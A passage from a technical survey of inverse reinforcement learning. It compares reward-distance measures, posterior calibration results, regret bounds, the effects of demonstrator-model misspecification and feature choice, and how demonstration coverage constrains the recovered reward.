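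The experiments are better evidence. On 20×20 grids, Nyanhongo and colleagues took samples from a reward and from a shaped version of it, so the correct distance was zero. SRRD needed the least data to come close to zero, followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, the samples covered under 10% of all transitions, and EPIC was barely better than a plain correlation with no canonical form. Dividing by the number of rewards actually found improved all three methods in most cases, and SRRD remained the best. But when random noise of up to five times the largest reward was added to one sample, none of the three did better than the plain correlation.

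A method could pass these tests by giving every pair of rewards a small distance. Nyanhongo and colleagues ruled this out with a second experiment. They took reward functions from several agents, including both hand-written and IRL-learned rewards, and identified which agent each came from by finding the nearest labelled rewards. Across seven domains and four kinds of reward, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. The gains were often small. For maximum-entropy rewards in the gridworld, accuracy was 70.0% with SRRD, 68.9% with DARD and 57.5% with EPIC.

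They left STARC out of these comparisons because it needs a value function, and they think computing one takes nearly as much computation as the planning that reward distances are meant to avoid. VAL needs less computation than full planning because it evaluates one fixed policy without improving it, but in a large environment that evaluation still requires training a network.

### What the user has to choose

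| Distance | Choices | What goes wrong with a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Distributions of states and actions for the averages, and a coverage distribution for the correlation | The correlation misses errors in places the coverage leaves out, or the averages include arbitrary rewards |
| DARD | A transition model, a distribution of actions and a coverage distribution | The distance describes an environment that the agent won't be in |
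| STARC | An environment, a canonical form (with a fixed policy for VAL), and measures of size and distance | The distance tracks regret less closely, or sampling noise inflates it |
| SRRD | The recorded transitions, and a rule for averages with missing entries | Some shaping remains and equivalent rewards look different |

Outside simulations, the true reward is usually unavailable, so the user has to compare a learned reward with something else. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other and trusting the largest group of similar ones, on the grounds that several methods reached the same answer independently. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share an assumption, such as the same model of the demonstrator.

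All four distances also require the discount factor, because shaping cancels only if the canonical form uses the same $\gamma$ as the shaping. If an analyst uses 0.5 instead of 0.9 on the three squares, the EPIC distance between the true reward and its shaped version rises from 0 to 0.81. Nyanhongo and colleagues didn't know the right value in their classification experiment, so they chose the one that classified the training rewards most accurately. An analyst with a single learned reward and no labelled examples can't choose $\gamma$ this way.

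## When can the stated uncertainty about the reward be trusted?

Reward distances compare one reward function with another, but a Bayesian method returns a distribution over reward functions. The distance from the mean to the true reward doesn't show whether the distribution's spread reflects how wrong the mean might be. If the true reward is 9, reporting 5 ± 1 is more dangerous than reporting 5 ± 4, because it gives the apprentice no reason to be careful.

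### Scoring a whole posterior

When the true reward is known, the most direct way to score a posterior is to take the logarithm of its density at that reward. Higher scores are better. Suppose the true reward of a square is 2. Posterior A is normal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and posterior B is normal with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05. B's mean is closer to the true reward but is still four of B's standard deviations away, so B scores −5.9 while A scores −1.4.

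Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the posterior's 90% intervals. A's interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6 and contains the true value, while B's runs from 1.72 to 1.88 and misses it. One interval is too little evidence to judge a method, so experimenters measure coverage over many squares and many worlds. A calibrated method has coverage close to 90%. Lower coverage means the method is overconfident, and coverage near 100% means its intervals are wider than necessary. However, a learner that ignores the demonstrations and returns the prior also has 90% coverage, as long as the true rewards come from that prior.

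Experimenters can also check an approximation against a long sampling run by measuring the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. For a single square, they can draw the same number of samples from each, sort both lists and average the gaps between matching entries. Two normal distributions with the same width whose means differ by 1 have a distance of 1. A small distance shows only that the approximation agrees with the sampler, and both may be based on the same wrong assumptions.

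For an apprentice, the reward function matters mainly through its effect on a policy's return. Suppose a policy has a return of 5 under nine of ten sampled reward functions and −20 under the tenth. Its mean return is 2.5. Its conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 10% level, which is the average over the worst 10% of cases, is −20. A planner can maximise CVaR instead of the mean to produce a more cautious policy.

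### QVIRL's test in 100 random worlds

Bajgar and colleagues used all of these measures in 100 random 8×8 gridworlds. They drew each square's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. A Boltzmann demonstrator with $\beta = 2$ gave five demonstrations of at most five steps each, so it visited at most 25 of the 64 squares. As a reference, they drew 5,000 samples from the posterior with ValueWalk. They gave AVRIL an advantage by using ten other worlds to choose the $\lambda$ that brought AVRIL closest to ValueWalk.

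| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside 90% intervals | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Wasserstein distance from ValueWalk | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Difference from ValueWalk's predicted policy (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

QVIRL's intervals are about as reliable as the sampler's, while AVRIL's fail to contain the true reward almost half the time. QVIRL does worse in the last row, where its predictions of the demonstrator's actions differ from ValueWalk's nearly as much as AVRIL's do.

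A learner that returned the prior unchanged would score about −2.52 on log density and 90% on coverage. ValueWalk's −2.43 is only slightly better, about the improvement we would expect if the demonstrations had narrowed each square's interval by 8%. AVRIL did far worse than it would have by ignoring the demonstrations. But scores for single squares don't measure most of what can be learned from the demonstrations, because choices give information about differences in reward between squares.

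The returns show that the posterior did contain useful information. Bajgar and colleagues scaled them so that, under the true reward, random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. The last two columns use ValueWalk's posterior in place of the true reward.

| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75 | 112 | 60 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 76 | 108 | 62 |
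| QVIRL, mean | 71 | 106 | 49 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 67 | 90 | 50 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22 | 5 | −86 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 37 | 27 | 14 |
| Truly optimal | 100 | 64 | −4 |
| Random | 0 | 5 | −17 |

Planning for the worst cases with QVIRL hardly improved performance in those cases, and the true return fell. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that QVIRL's posterior is less accurate in the tails than at the mean. With AVRIL, the same cautious planning improved the policy from worse than random to mediocre.

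A low score under the posterior doesn't show that a policy is bad. Even the truly optimal policy scores badly, because it uses information that the demonstrations don't contain. Suppose the demonstrator never visited a square whose true reward is 2. A learner that knows only the prior expects −1 per step from that square, and about −6.3 in the worst 10% of cases. The optimal policy doesn't avoid such squares and may stay on them, so it looks risky judged by the demonstrations alone.

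ValueWalk's apprentice earned 75, although its posterior predicted an average of 112. Part of this gap may come from the scaling, which depends on each world's true reward. It may also arise because Bajgar and colleagues made the best tenth of the squares terminal, and the learner's prior did not account for this rule. Ordinary squares were therefore worse, on average, than the prior implied.

Apart from that rule, the learner's assumptions were correct. The true rewards came from its prior, the demonstrator followed the Boltzmann model, and the learner knew $\beta$. Under these conditions, exact Bayesian intervals are guaranteed to have the right coverage on average. The test therefore measures how well each method approximates the posterior, and provides little evidence about intervals for a demonstrator who breaks the assumptions.

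Bajgar and colleagues did vary one assumption, the demonstrator's reliability $\beta$. They trained QVIRL with four values of $\beta$ on demonstrators that ranged from random to optimal. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one, and in general a slight underestimate of $\beta$ did less harm than an overestimate. They measured the probability that QVIRL gave to the best action, so the experiment doesn't show how a wrong $\beta$ affects the intervals.

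### From posterior samples to a bound on regret

Someone deciding whether to let a robot lift hospital patients needs to know how much worse its policy might be than the best one. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute an upper bound on this regret without knowing the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. Without a limit of this kind, rescaling the reward could make the regret any size at all. Their method works for any policy, including one written by hand:

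1. Draw $N$ rewards from the posterior with a version of PolicyWalk that keeps the weights at the required size.
2. For each sampled reward $R_i$, compute the regret the policy would have if $R_i$ were true, $Z_i = V^*_{R_i} - V^{\pi}_{R_i}$.
3. Sort the results from smallest to largest.
4. Return the $k$th one, where

$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + F^{-1}(1-\delta)\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12 \right\rceil$$

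and $F^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

With $\alpha = 0.95$, the target is the regret that 95% of the posterior stays below, known as the 0.95 value at risk. The extra term allows for having only a finite number of samples. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th, which leaves 495 samples. For 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the formula gives the 478th value, whereas a plain estimate would use the 471st. Drawing more samples narrows this gap, but it doesn't protect against the 5% of the posterior beyond the target or against a posterior that is wrong.

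They tested the bound in 200 random 9×9 worlds with eight kinds of terrain, using optimal demonstrations of 100 steps. They compared it with Syed and Schapire's 2008 concentration bound, which limits how far the average feature totals in a sample of demonstrations can be from the demonstrator's true totals.

| Demonstrations | Average excess of the 0.95 value-at-risk bound over the true regret | Syed and Schapire's bound |
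|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The new bound was at or above the true regret in 98% of the worlds. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and weights of this size, no policy in these worlds can have a regret above 10, so the older bound is uninformative with fewer than about 200 demonstrations.

Brown and Niekum's bound is tighter than Syed and Schapire's partly because it covers only most of the posterior, whereas Syed and Schapire's covers every possible set of weights, including ones that the demonstrated actions make very unlikely. Brown and Niekum's bound therefore depends on the prior and on the model of the demonstrator.

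A driving simulation shows why it can help to ignore unlikely rewards. Brown and Niekum gave the program one demonstration of a car that changed lanes at random and avoided every collision, then had it rank three policies. They compared their bound with a worst-case bound, which puts all the weight on the feature whose total differs most from its total in the demonstration.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 0.95 value-at-risk bound |
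|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last because that driver differs most from the demonstration in the time it spends in the right lane. The posterior assigns low probability to a reward that depends only on lanes, since the demonstrator kept changing lanes to avoid cars.

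The bound became less reliable when the demonstrator made mistakes. In another set of gridworlds, the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. This violates the Boltzmann model, which assumes that mistakes are rarer the more reward they lose. With $\beta = 50$, the bound was often below the true regret, because the learner treated the random actions as deliberate choices. Values of $\beta$ above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds that were still tighter than the worst-case bound. Brown and Niekum could check their bounds against the true regret, and they left choosing $\beta$ for a real demonstrator to future work.

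### Can behaviour show whether the model of the demonstrator is right?

People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's mistakes and preferences cannot be learned together from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy and so includes all of the person's biases. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly knows only what the reward and planner produce together.

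Suppose someone always turns left at a fork. They may prefer left and choose well, prefer right and always pick the worse option, or not care and turn left from habit. Watching them at other forks doesn't show which is true, because a planner that reliably picks the worse option can explain their behaviour there too. The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity, since $\beta = 1$ with $d = 1.39$ and $\beta = -1$ with $d = -1.39$ both predict a left turn 80% of the time.

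The usual response to such problems is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Adding a few instructions to the program for the simplest explanation runs its planner on its reward, which gives the person's policy. A few more turn that policy into a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, paired with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward. The resulting explanation is empty, yet its program is only slightly longer than the shortest one. A few extra instructions can also reverse a sensible explanation, by flipping the sign of the reward and having the planner flip it back.

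They also argue that any sensible explanation is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to record every bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This claim is a conjecture, and all of the results assume a reasonable programming language. But the reversed reward remains a problem even if the conjecture is false, because the reversed explanation is about as long as the sensible one.

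Bayesian IRL avoids the reversed reward by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones. The assumption is reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it has to come from somewhere other than the demonstrations, and any interval the method reports is conditional on it.

### How wrong can the model be?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before the recovered reward is wrong. They assume unlimited data and count the recovered reward as correct if it has the same optimal policies as the true one or, under a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

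| Assumed model | Errors that still give the right optimal policies | Errors that still give the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but no simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |
| Perfect optimality | None | None (the ranking is unknown even if the model is right) |

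The Boltzmann model can therefore often be wrong about how the demonstrator chooses and still yield a good policy in the same environment. Suppose three options have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0, and the demonstrator takes them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The model correctly ranks the first option highest but ranks the third above the second, so the apprentice does badly once the first option disappears, as with estimate B earlier. The guarantee also fails wherever the demonstrator's most common choice is a mistake, such as when a driver keeps to an old route after a faster road has opened.

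None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition rule. For example, the shaped rewards for the robot on three squares fit its trip to the goal at $\gamma = 0.9$ but not at $\gamma = 0.5$. Skalse and Abate find this result surprising, because researchers usually pick $\gamma$ somewhat arbitrarily. But the theorem requires the optimal policies to be exactly right, and they expected a nearly correct $\gamma$ to give nearly correct policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the negative result to a wide class of behavioural models.

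Later work measured how much an error in the model of the person can affect the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) reached a similar result for environments with continuous actions. As *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, even an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the error in the reward parameters almost arbitrarily large.

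For example, at the fork with $\beta = 1$, the inferred reward difference is 6.9 for a demonstrator who turns left 99.9% of the time and 13.8 for one who turns left 99.9999% of the time, although the two behave differently only about once in a thousand trips. If the first demonstrator's rare right turns are slips unrelated to reward, the estimate of the reward difference still depends on them.

These theorems describe what can go wrong in the worst case but don't show how often that happens with human data. A prior that assigns low probability to the problematic rewards can help if it is accurate.

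### Weaker assumptions and labelled data

Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem might still be solvable. They note that people constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. They infer from this that people share assumptions not learned from observation alone, and suggest that building a few of these into an algorithm might let it learn the rest from data. Skalse and Abate's result for the Boltzmann model offers some support, since assuming that the demonstrator takes the best actions most often is enough to find the optimal policies.

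Another approach is to learn the biases. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Shah and colleagues did this in 2019 using examples of behaviour with known rewards. They trained a network that imitates planning to predict a demonstrator's policy from the reward. Given a new policy, they searched for the reward that would make the network produce it. Their method works only in small worlds where the program can list every state.

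Schwarzer and colleagues' supervised reward inference (SRI) uses no model of planning. It trains two networks on a set of tasks, each with recorded behaviour and some states labelled with their true reward. The first network turns the behaviour into a short list of numbers that describes the task. The second uses this list to predict the reward in any given state, and training minimises the squared error. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the prediction approaches the posterior mean reward, which is the right reward to plan with. The proof assumes that the networks can represent this mean, that training finds the best fit, and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data.

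SRI was tested on a simulated robot arm, with a score of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for getting no closer to it. In one task, the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but in the recorded behaviour it only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. Agents trained on SRI's rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for agents trained on the true reward, and none of the standard imitation methods scored above 0.

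SRI also handled demonstrations that circled the wrong place, because the error was consistent. With 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, it scored 0.93 on reaching and 0.78 on picking and placing. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task, the scores fell to 0.50 and 0.02. On Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, SRI did at least as well as their method with every kind of biased demonstrator.

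This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the labels supply the information that behaviour lacks. In these experiments, a simulator provided the labels, and a program made the mistakes in the same way during training and testing. A researcher could collect such data from people by assigning them tasks with known rewards. But people may behave differently when they pursue their own goals, and SRI has no guarantee if they do.

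SRI also returns a single reward with no measure of uncertainty. Most of its failures occurred when the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the new agent might go. The predicted reward was sometimes too high in the places they didn't cover, and the agent exploited it.

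## How does the number of reward features affect recovery?

The designer has to choose which features the reward can depend on, and a poor choice can spoil the recovered reward, just as a wrong model of the demonstrator can. A long list of features is less likely to omit something important, but the learner then has to estimate more weights from the same demonstrations, so coincidences in them can mislead it. Searching the larger space of rewards also takes more computing time. And more rewards may explain the same behaviour equally well, which neither more computing time nor more demonstrations of the same kind can fix.

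### How many more demonstrations do extra features require?

Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two doors five times. The learner records irrelevant features of the doors, and each feature is equally likely to belong to either door. The probability that a given feature belongs to the chosen door all five times is 1/32. With 8 such features, there is a 22% chance that at least one matches every choice. With 80, the chance is 92%. Five more choices reduce it to about 7.5%, because each new choice halves the probability that a given feature has matched them all. Having ten times as many features therefore requires only three or four more choices to keep the risk about the same, so the number of choices needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

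Abbeel and Ng proved a less favourable result for their feature-matching algorithm. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, each between 0 and 1, that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and that the learner can plan in the true environment. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the apprentice's expected return is at most $\epsilon$ below the demonstrator's if the number of demonstrations $m$ satisfies

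$$m \;\geq\; \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

This grows as $k \log k$. A later theorem by Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, replaces the factor $2k$ in front with a constant, which is 18 if all the planning is exact. For $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 1$, a tenth of the largest possible loss, the two bounds are:

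| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9,200 | 10,400 |
| 80 | 129,000 | 14,500 |
| 800 | 1,660,000 | 18,700 |

Going from 8 to 80 features multiplies the first bound by 14 and the second by 1.4.

In both proofs, the learner estimates the demonstrator's average total for each feature, and the chance that any of the $k$ estimates is badly off is at most $k$ times the chance for one of them. This produces the logarithm, as in the example with the doors. The proofs differ in how they turn errors in the totals into lost reward. Abbeel and Ng bound the lost reward by the Euclidean length of the list of errors. If 80 totals are each off by 0.1, that length is $0.1\sqrt{80}$, or about 0.89. To keep it small, each total has to be $\sqrt{k}$ times as accurate, which takes $k$ times as many demonstrations. Syed and Schapire use the fact that the absolute weights add up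 to at most 1, so the lost reward can't exceed the largest single error, here 0.1.

Syed and Schapire believe that their analysis also applies to one of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms, so the gap in the table probably comes from the proofs rather than the algorithms. Their setup allows only non-negative weights, but a designer can represent negative weights by adding the negative of each feature. This doubles $k$, which hardly changes $\log k$. The limit on the total weight matters more. If each of the $k$ weights could be as large as 1, the errors could add up across features, and the same argument would require a number of demonstrations proportional to $k^2 \log k$.

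In practice, far fewer demonstrations can be enough. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng divided a 128×128 grid into 64 regions, gave each region its own feature and put rewards in about a tenth of them. Their bound requires roughly 100,000 demonstrations to limit the loss to a tenth of its maximum, but the apprentice nearly matched the demonstrator's performance after a few. It needed fewer still when they told it in advance which regions had rewards.

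Both theorems limit how much reward the apprentice loses, but not the error in the recovered weights. In one of Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments, the demonstrator drove in the middle lane for two minutes and ignored all other cars, and the apprentice also spent all its time in the middle lane. But the recovered weights were −0.51 for the right lane and −0.02 for driving off the road on the right. These weights penalize using the right lane much more than leaving the road, although nothing in the intended driving style implied that.

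### One feature for every state

At the upper extreme, every state has its own reward. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case for $n$ states and $k$ actions ($k$ no longer counts features). Their learner already knows the demonstrator's policy and uses samples to estimate the transition rule. They prove that $O(n^2 \log nk)$ samples are enough to find a reward under which that policy is optimal in the true environment.

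The theorem requires that there be a reward, with absolute values that add up to 1, under which the demonstrated action leads to better states than any alternative by at least a fixed margin. Halving this margin quadruples the number of samples needed, and if the margin is zero, no finite number is enough.

The $n^2$ comes from errors in the transition probabilities, not from having more rewards to estimate. Small errors compound as the learner looks further ahead, and the proof allows for their spread through all $n$ states. In the published version of the paper, Komanduru and Honorio replace $n^2$ with $d^2$, where $d$ is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. On a grid of 100 squares where each move can lead to at most five squares, this lowers the bound by a factor of about 380 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

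Both versions also assume a fixed value for the smallest probability of reaching any given state in one step from the start. That probability has to shrink as states are added, so the full bound grows faster than the short formula does. The bound also guarantees only that the recovered reward is in the feasible set, and that reward may still be the wrong one.

### A larger space to search

If each weight can take ten values, 8 features allow $10^8$ rewards and 80 features allow $10^{80}$, so no algorithm tries them all. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works in rounds, and the worst-case number of rounds grows as $k \log k$. Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights and, after each round, shifts weight towards the features on which the apprentice lags behind the demonstrator. Its number of rounds grows only as $\log k$. Each round requires solving a planning problem, so this difference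 matters, unlike the gap between the sample bounds. But worst cases can be misleading here too, as Abbeel and Ng stopped after 30 rounds in their driving simulator, which had 15 features.

For samplers, the planning behind each sample can matter more than the number of weights, as the speed of Bayesian REX showed.

A short list of features can also contain a lot of information that doesn't come from the demonstrations. Syed and Schapire gave their algorithm three features for a driving game (speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road) and specified that more of each was better. The demonstrator drove slowly and hit other cars more than twice a second. The learned policy drove at medium speed and hit no cars. With no demonstrator, the algorithm produced a policy that drove as fast as it could without risking a collision. The good driving came from the designers' assumption about the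 features, and the same assumption would make the algorithm misinterpret a demonstrator who wanted to crash.

### Irrelevant features in Objectworld

One way to deal with a long list is to let the learner work out which features matter. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, did this in 2011 with a method called GPIRL. Its Gaussian process, which favours similar rewards for similar states, measures similarity by

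$$k(x, x') = b\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac12 \sum_i \Lambda_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$th feature of a state, $b$ sets the overall size of the rewards, and $\Lambda_i$ is the relevance of the feature. If $\Lambda_i$ is close to zero, the reward can hardly depend on that feature. GPIRL learns these relevances from the demonstrations along with the reward, and a penalty pushes them towards zero.

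The test environment, Objectworld, was a 32×32 grid scattered with objects, each with an inner and an outer colour. The learner received its distance to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour. Only the distances to two outer colours affected the reward, which was positive both within three squares of the first and within two squares of the second, negative near the first alone, and zero elsewhere. Levine and colleagues varied the number of colours from 2 to 12, which gave 4 to 24 distances. In another version, they turned each distance into yes-or-no features, such as "within five squares of red", for a total of 128 to 768 features.

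With two colours and at least 16 demonstrations of eight steps each, GPIRL's rewards led to policies as good as those from the true reward. With 32 demonstrations, this held for up to 12 colours. The rewards also worked in new grids with the objects in different places, which they wouldn't have done if GPIRL had relied on the wrong colours. Maximum-entropy IRL did worse than GPIRL throughout, even with a Laplace prior, which improved its results.

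Methods that use a weighted sum of the given features could not have represented the true reward even without the irrelevant features, because it depended on a combination of two colours. Their results therefore don't show that irrelevant features defeat them. Levine and colleagues say that they chose tasks that would be hard for such methods, and that they would expect maximum-entropy IRL to perform comparably if the reward were a weighted sum of known features. Objectworld was also easier for GPIRL in one respect, because the experimenters placed the objects at random. Irrelevant colours therefore had no systematic connection with relevant ones, whereas real features often vary together.

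In a highway simulator, the true reward favoured speed, except near police vehicles. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the older methods on the road where the demonstrations took place, but much better on new roads. The older methods had learned rewards that worked on the original road without depending on the right features.

### When a feature is missing

A short list of features can cause errors that more data won't fix. Suppose a person walking through a park chooses between a shaded path and a sunny one at every junction. Shade is worth 2 and nothing else matters, so with $\beta = 1$ the person takes the shaded path 88% of the time. The shaded path is the grassy one at 90% of the junctions, and the sunny path is the grassy one at the other 10%. The designer recorded which path has grass but forgot to record shade.

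The person takes the grassy path about 80% of the time, so the learner gives grass a weight of $\ln(0.805/0.195)$, or 1.42, although its true weight is zero. In a second park, where grass grows only in the sun, the apprentice takes the sunny path at every junction and loses 2 each time. More demonstrations in the first park only narrow the learner's estimate around the wrong weight. After 1,000 choices, starting from a flat prior, its 90% interval for the weight on grass runs from about 1.3 to 1.5.

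Adding shade to the list solves the problem, but only if some junctions separate it from grass:

| Features recorded | How often shade and grass coincide | Weight on grass | Weight on shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 90% of junctions | 1.42 | – |
| Grass and shade | 90% of junctions | 0 | 2 |
| Grass and shade | Every junction | any $g$ | $2 - g$ |

(The weights are those that the learner would reach with unlimited data.)

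Theorems on apprenticeship learning allow for missing features. If the best weighted sum of the available features is within $\epsilon_R$ of the true reward in every state, Syed and Schapire's guarantee weakens by $2\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, however many demonstrations the learner sees. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.1 per state adds 2 to the possible loss. The guarantee covers only the environment where the demonstrations took place.

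### Features that the demonstrations never separate

In the last row of the table, a longer feature list makes more rewards fit the choices. If shade and grass always coincide, the choices reveal only the sum of their weights, so the split between them depends on the prior. Independent normal priors with the same variance split the sum evenly, which leaves the apprentice in the second park indifferent between the paths. A Laplace prior, which designers often use to remove unnecessary features, doesn't produce a single most probable split. Giving 2 to shade, 2 to grass or 1 to each is equally probable, because the absolute weights add up to 2 in each case.

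The problem is milder when the two features nearly coincide. With 100 junctions, ten of which separate the features, the standard error is about 0.3 for the sum of the weights and about 1 for their difference. Most of the data help estimate the sum, but only those ten junctions show whether the person wants shade or grass.

### Asking the demonstrator about a feature

The demonstrator may also care about a feature without showing it. A person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to steer clear of a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

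$$P(\tau) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the trajectory $\tau$. Only the product $\beta_i w_i$ affects the behaviour. A product near zero may mean that the person doesn't care about the laptop ($w_i = 0$) or that they weren't paying attention to it ($\beta_i = 0$).

ASQ (Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying) looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep the things they attend to within a narrow range. How much variation counts as wide depends on the feature, so ASQ simulates demonstrators who attend to every possible subset of the features, records how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they don't, and finds the subset that best matches the real data. There are 16 subsets of 4 features and 256 of 8, so a language model first removes features that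 seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. When it learns the reward, it gives the named feature a high $\beta_i$ in the new demonstrations and a low one in the old.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup across a table. Four features mattered, namely the cup's tilt, its height above the table, and its distances from a laptop and a person. The simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then as many as five more on request. With one feature ignored, ASQ's requests led to better rewards than requests about random features, and its results approached those of a program that was told which feature the demonstrator had ignored. Adding four irrelevant objects, such as a fork and an apple, didn't remove the advantage. But the simulated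 demonstrator followed the formula above and attended to exactly the features that the robot named, which real people may not do.

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real arm by hand. Each person gave corrective demonstrations in three conditions, with three demonstrations for each of two features:

| What the robot did before asking | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
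| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed the movement it currently thought best | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Naming the feature did better than the other two conditions by a statistically significant margin, but the gain was only about 2% of the range of possible rewards. The gain also depended on the adjusted coefficients. Without them, the demonstrations in that condition lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as in the other two. When the researchers applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. So most of the benefit came from telling the learner which feature the new demonstrations were about. Naming the feature gives the learner a reason to assume that the demonstrations are about it, and participants did report concentrating on it, whereas those who watched the robot's movement often misidentified the problem.

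The study with people didn't test whether ASQ can find the correct feature, because the explanation always named it. Participants also knew from the start that all four features mattered, so the study didn't cover the case where someone varies a feature because they don't care about it.

Variation is weak evidence of which features someone pays attention to when those features are correlated. In the first park, someone who pays attention only to shade also takes grassy paths fairly consistently, so they appear to pay attention to grass too. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats each feature's variation as independent of the others. ASQ also can't query a feature that isn't on its list, so it wouldn't have revealed that the designer forgot about shade.

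## How does it matter which situations the demonstrations cover?

Grass and shade coincided at 90 of the 100 junctions, so only the other ten showed which of the two the person wanted. The 90 made the dataset larger and covered more of the park, but didn't help answer that question. A large dataset can cover few states, and even one that covers many states can leave important differences between rewards untested.

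Suppose each metre a hiker walks lowers her reward by $c$, and each metre of mud lowers it by a further $m$. Her usual trail has one metre of mud, and going round it adds three metres. She goes round, so if she always makes the best choice, $m \geq 3c$. A hundred more walks on this trail only repeat the inequality. Ten new trails with the same amount of mud and the same detour add new states but no new inequality. On another trail, avoiding two metres of mud adds twelve metres, and she walks straight through. This walk shows that $2m \leq 12c$, or $m \leq 6c$, while the others give only a lower limit on $m$.

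Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, work with the general form of these inequalities. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the demonstrator always acts optimally, then taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of action $b$ implies

$$w^{\top}\big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\big) \geq 0,$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ lists the expected discounted feature totals from taking $a$ and then following the demonstrator's policy. Each inequality rules out the weights on one side of a plane. Larian and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the volume of the weights that satisfy every inequality, counting only weight vectors of length 1 or less. If both of the hiker's costs are positive, her first choice leaves about 20% of the possible weights, and the walk through the mud halves that to 10%. A choice rules out nothing if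 both actions lead to the same totals, or if earlier choices already imply the inequality.

### Why does a skilled demonstrator cover less?

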